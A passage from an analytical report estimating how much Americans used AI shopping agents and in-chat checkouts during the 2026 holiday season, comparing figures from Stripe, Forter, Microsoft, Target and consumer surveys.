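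Payments data support the lower figure. FinWave Japan's *Stripe、BFCMのAIエージェント購買額は9月1日比115倍 小売・旅行が中心* (2026) reports that, according to Stripe, agents' purchases had reached an annual rate of more than $1 billion. That is about $2.7 million a day, or roughly 12,600 orders at Forter's average of $218. Huxiu cites an Adobe figure of $13.1 billion for Americans' online spending on Black Friday, which would be about 134 million orders at $98 each. By these estimates, the agents in Stripe's data would have placed about one order in 10,600.

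This estimate mixes three companies' data, and Stripe's total may include purchases outside the United States and leave out some agents, but probably not most of them. Three agents, Meta's Muse, xAI's Grok and the newer Instinct, placed 78% of agents' orders on Forter's network that week, and all three can pay through Stripe's Link service (Konrad, 2026, in *Data*). If 0.4% were right for all American online shopping, agents would have placed about 535,000 orders on Black Friday, more than 40 times the number Stripe's total implies.

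Orders placed by agents are growing very fast from this small base. Forter counted 197 times as many in the five days to Cyber Monday as in the 2025 peak season. Stripe's total was 115 times its level on 1 September 2026, but starting from that date makes the growth look larger, because Meta introduced Muse later that month. By Black Friday week, Muse was placing 53% of agents' orders on Forter's network.

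Stripe also reported that 41% of the people who bought through agents over the Black Friday weekend were doing so for the first time. The other 59% had done it before, which is some evidence that people who try an agent find it worth using again. Until mid-November, more than 40% of agents' spending at Stripe went to flights, hotels and other travel, rather than the sort of thing Walmart sells. Retail took the lead only on Black Friday itself, with 63%.

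Traffic figures are a poor substitute for order counts. *AI shopping traffic quadruples in commercetools Black Week* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that visits by shopping agents quadrupled in a month at commercetools, whose software runs online shops. The platform handled 42.7 million orders during Black Week, but commercetools did not disclose how many of them agents placed. In August 2025 the cybersecurity company HUMAN Security found that 86.6% of agents' traffic went to product and search pages and that agents rarely reached a checkout.

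### Ordering through an agent and tapping "Buy"

Shoppers in Walmart's pilot chose the product themselves, but someone using a shopping agent may just tell it to order a quiet kettle for under $60, leaving it to choose the kettle and check out. A person who would happily pay in ChatGPT for a kettle they had chosen might never let software choose one for them. Low use of agents is therefore only indirect evidence about Walmart's result.

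Forter's data are more useful here because they separate agents by how they pay. ChatGPT and Google's assistant use the Agentic Commerce Protocol and Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, which let a chatbot use a shop's checkout. Muse, Grok, Instinct and ChatGPT Agent (a separate OpenAI product) use the shop's ordinary web pages, as a person would. Purchases through a protocol are the most similar to Instant Checkout, although a person may not have confirmed each one in the same way.

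ChatGPT placed 18% of AI agents' orders in Black Friday week through the Agentic Commerce Protocol, more than eight months after OpenAI announced it was pulling back from Instant Checkout. Some form of checkout through the protocol evidently remained available, perhaps to the "approved partners" mentioned in OpenAI's merchant documentation.

The protocols' share of agents' orders fell from 85% in the week of 7 September to 20% in the week of 23 November. But agents' total orders grew about 16-fold over roughly the same period, so the number of protocol orders would have nearly quadrupled, partly because of the Black Friday sales. If agents placed 100 orders in the September week, 85 went through a protocol and 15 through shops' own pages. By late November they would have placed 1,600, with 320 through a protocol and 1,280 through shops' own pages.

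Muse and Grok had a large advantage in this comparison because they can try to buy from any shop with a website, whereas ChatGPT and Google can use a protocol only at shops that support it. The falling share therefore reflects where each agent can shop more than how people prefer to pay.

### Other checkouts inside a platform

Several other companies have let people buy without leaving a chatbot or social network. The table includes Target's merchant-run app because it has a basket for several items, which Instant Checkout lacked.

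| Checkout | Who pays whom | Basket | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etsy and Shopify merchants in Instant Checkout | Shopper pays merchant; merchant pays OpenAI a fee per purchase | One item at a time | Etsy reported no large volume of sales; no known conversion rate |
| Target's app in ChatGPT | Shopper pays Target; any fee to OpenAI is unclear | Several items, one checkout | Target describes sales through agents as small |
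| Gap and others in Google's Gemini | Retailer handles the order; Google's fee is unclear | Google's protocol supports several items | No known result from Gap; Google placed 2% of agents' orders on Forter's network |
| Microsoft's Copilot Checkout | PayPal, Shopify and Stripe support payments; Microsoft's fee is unclear | Unclear | Microsoft claims 194% higher conversion for journeys involving Copilot |
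| Facebook and Instagram, until August 2025 | Meta's fee is unclear | Unclear | No known conversion rate |

#### Target and Gap

Target's app shows that a shared basket doesn't guarantee large sales. Shoppers can tag Target in ChatGPT, describe an occasion and buy the suggested products together (Wahba, 2026, *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*). That removes the problem Danker blamed for Walmart's result. Yet Target's chief executive, Michael Fiddelke, told analysts in November that agentic shopping still accounted for only a small amount of sales. He did not single out the ChatGPT app, and a small amount for Target could still be many millions of dollars. The app could also have a very high conversion rate but low sales if few ChatGPT users know they can tag Target.

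In March, Axios called Gap's decision to sell inside Gemini an early test of whether shoppers would start completing purchases in a chat. Gap does not appear to have published any results.

Forter's count is the closest thing to a public result for Google. In Black Friday week, ChatGPT placed nine times as many orders as Google on Forter's network. Google's orders were also small, averaging $116 from September to November, about half the average for all agents. If the lack of a shared basket kept in-chat orders small, we might expect Google's to be larger than ChatGPT's, which averaged $238. But people may have used Google for cheaper kinds of goods, and Forter's merchants may not include many of the retailers that sell through Gemini.

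#### Microsoft's 194%

The only favourable conversion figure comes from Microsoft, which launched Copilot Checkout on 8 January 2026 to let people buy inside Copilot, its AI assistant. PPC Land reports that Microsoft, citing internal data, claims that shopping journeys involving Copilot led to 53% more purchases within 30 minutes, and that conversion was 194% higher when the shopper clearly intended to buy. A rate 194% higher is almost three times as high, so this looks like the reverse of Walmart's result.

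The companies compared different things, so the two results don't conflict. Walmart compared two places to pay after a conversation with ChatGPT. Microsoft's claim is about shopping journeys that involved Copilot, wherever the shopper paid. Someone who asked Copilot about headphones and then bought them on the shop's website would presumably count. So Copilot could be very good at helping people choose headphones even if nobody liked its checkout.

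Microsoft's claim may also reflect a selection effect. PPC Land's wording doesn't make clear whether the journeys without Copilot also had to show clear intent to buy. Suppose shoppers who intend to buy convert at 5% with or without Copilot, and the average for all shopping journeys is 1.7%. Comparing Copilot users who intend to buy with that average would show a 194% higher conversion rate, even though Copilot had no effect. Even if Microsoft compared only shoppers with clear intent, those who ask an assistant about a product may be closer to buying it. PPC Land saw Walmart's result as a reason to examine Microsoft's figures carefully.

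#### Meta's earlier retreat

Meta had phased out its checkouts on Facebook and Instagram by August 2025. PPC Land says they "underperformed expectations", as OpenAI's did. Meta's checkouts involved no chatbot, so if PPC Land is right, distrust of AI can't be the only reason people avoid paying inside a platform.

An Instagram user who tapped on a photograph of a dress might have preferred to buy it on the shop's own website, where she could check the returns policy or use a discount code. But Meta could also have closed the checkout because merchants disliked it, even if shoppers liked it.

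Muse, Meta's next attempt, adds goods to the basket and pays on the retailer's own pages. In its first holiday season, it placed more orders on Forter's network than all the other agents combined. Retailers that objected to Instant Checkout because it took over their basket have less reason to object to Muse, though they still lose the chance to show shoppers their other products.

### What shoppers say they would do

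Surveys consistently find that people use AI much more for research than for buying. PYMNTS's *Black Friday 2026* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,387 American consumers that its own research arm ran on 27 and 28 November. Of those who bought something on Black Friday, 57% said they had used AI for at least some purchases, up from 50% a year earlier. Of these AI users, 48% said it had decided or strongly influenced which store they bought from, and 40% said the same about which product they bought. They also used it to compare options, track prices and find discount codes.

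A shopper who asked ChatGPT which store had the cheapest air fryer and then paid at that store would count among the 57%. If every Black Friday buyer had placed one order, agents would have placed about one order for every 3,500 buyers who used AI. The true ratio could be quite different, since many people place several orders, and PYMNTS and Manic may not cover the same shops.

In September, 69% of US consumers planned to use AI while shopping for the holidays, according to data from the marketing company Impact cited in EMARKETER's *Cyber Week will show how well retailers have adopted AI* (2026). Finding deals, comparing prices and summarising promotions tied as the most popular uses. The other uses EMARKETER lists, such as checking local stock and summarising reviews, are also kinds of research. Shopify (2026), which surveyed 18,000 consumers in nine countries or regions, likewise describes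 shoppers as using AI to widen their options.

The highlighted results from these surveys aren't directly about payment. A photo caption in Wahba's article reports that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted generative AI to handle transactions on their behalf. The caption does not name the pollster, the country or the sample size, and it paraphrases the question. The paraphrase matters because "on their behalf" sounds like a shopping agent making the purchase, and some of the remaining 77% might not object to tapping "Buy" in a chat themselves.

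Forrester's March survey measures behavior more directly than questions about trust do, because respondents reported what they had done, but it still depends on their memories.

Consumers' intentions to use AI for research are fairly close to their behaviour, with 69% planning to use it and 57% of Black Friday buyers saying they did. The gap is much wider for payment. If the 23% who trust AI with a transaction placed as many orders per person as everyone else, and used an agent for just one in 100 of them, agents would place about one order in 435, which is 14 times Manic's figure.

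Trusting an agent doesn't give people a reason to use one. A regular Walmart customer with a saved card can reorder detergent in a few taps and may see no point in asking software to do it. Polls can also overstate use because telling a pollster that you would let an agent spend your money carries no risk, whereas a real agent might buy the wrong television. But polls can understate use too. People often dismiss a new way of paying until a friend shows them that it works, and 41% of Stripe's agent users that weekend had evidently just changed their habits.

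### How many people could have bought this way?

Use may also be low because few people had a good agent, or a shop that would accept one. Visa told 22 personal AI agents to shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, with 15 trips per agent. Wahba reports that only 57% of the 330 trips ended in a suitable purchase or at least a suitable suggestion. Some agents failed to ask whether the television had to work with a games console. Visa earns money when agents pay with its cards, so it had little reason to understate their performance.

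OpenAI had only just begun to offer some of the necessary tools. Konrad wrote in October that OpenAI was not yet using Stripe's Link for purchases by agents. In November it introduced a wallet that lets agents pay with American Express, Visa or Mastercard within limits the customer sets. Christmas shoppers had at most a few weeks to find out about it, connect a card and set a spending limit.

Some shops also block agents, deliberately or by accident. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that it had sent covert agents into Amazon's store without permission. PPC Land describes Amazon as the main exception among large retailers, most of which welcome agents, though Amazon is itself very large. Forter warns that shops' rules for blocking malicious bots can also block agents such as Muse, because both look like automated browsers. Forter sells tools for telling them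 apart, so it has an interest in giving this warning, but the problem is plausible.

Muse's launch suggests how much availability matters. In the week that Forter first detected Muse, orders from agents were 229% higher than a month earlier. The increase probably came from people who were already willing to use an agent and had been waiting for one that was easy to get and worked in most shops, since American shoppers' trust in agents is unlikely to have tripled in a month.

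Accenture Song's chief, Ndidi Oteh, thinks agents could make 10% of purchases in the next holiday season. That would take about a tenfold increase if their share is already just under 1%, or a 615-fold increase if it is one order in 6,150. The larger increase is about three times the growth Forter measured in a year when Meta had the most successful agent launch so far.
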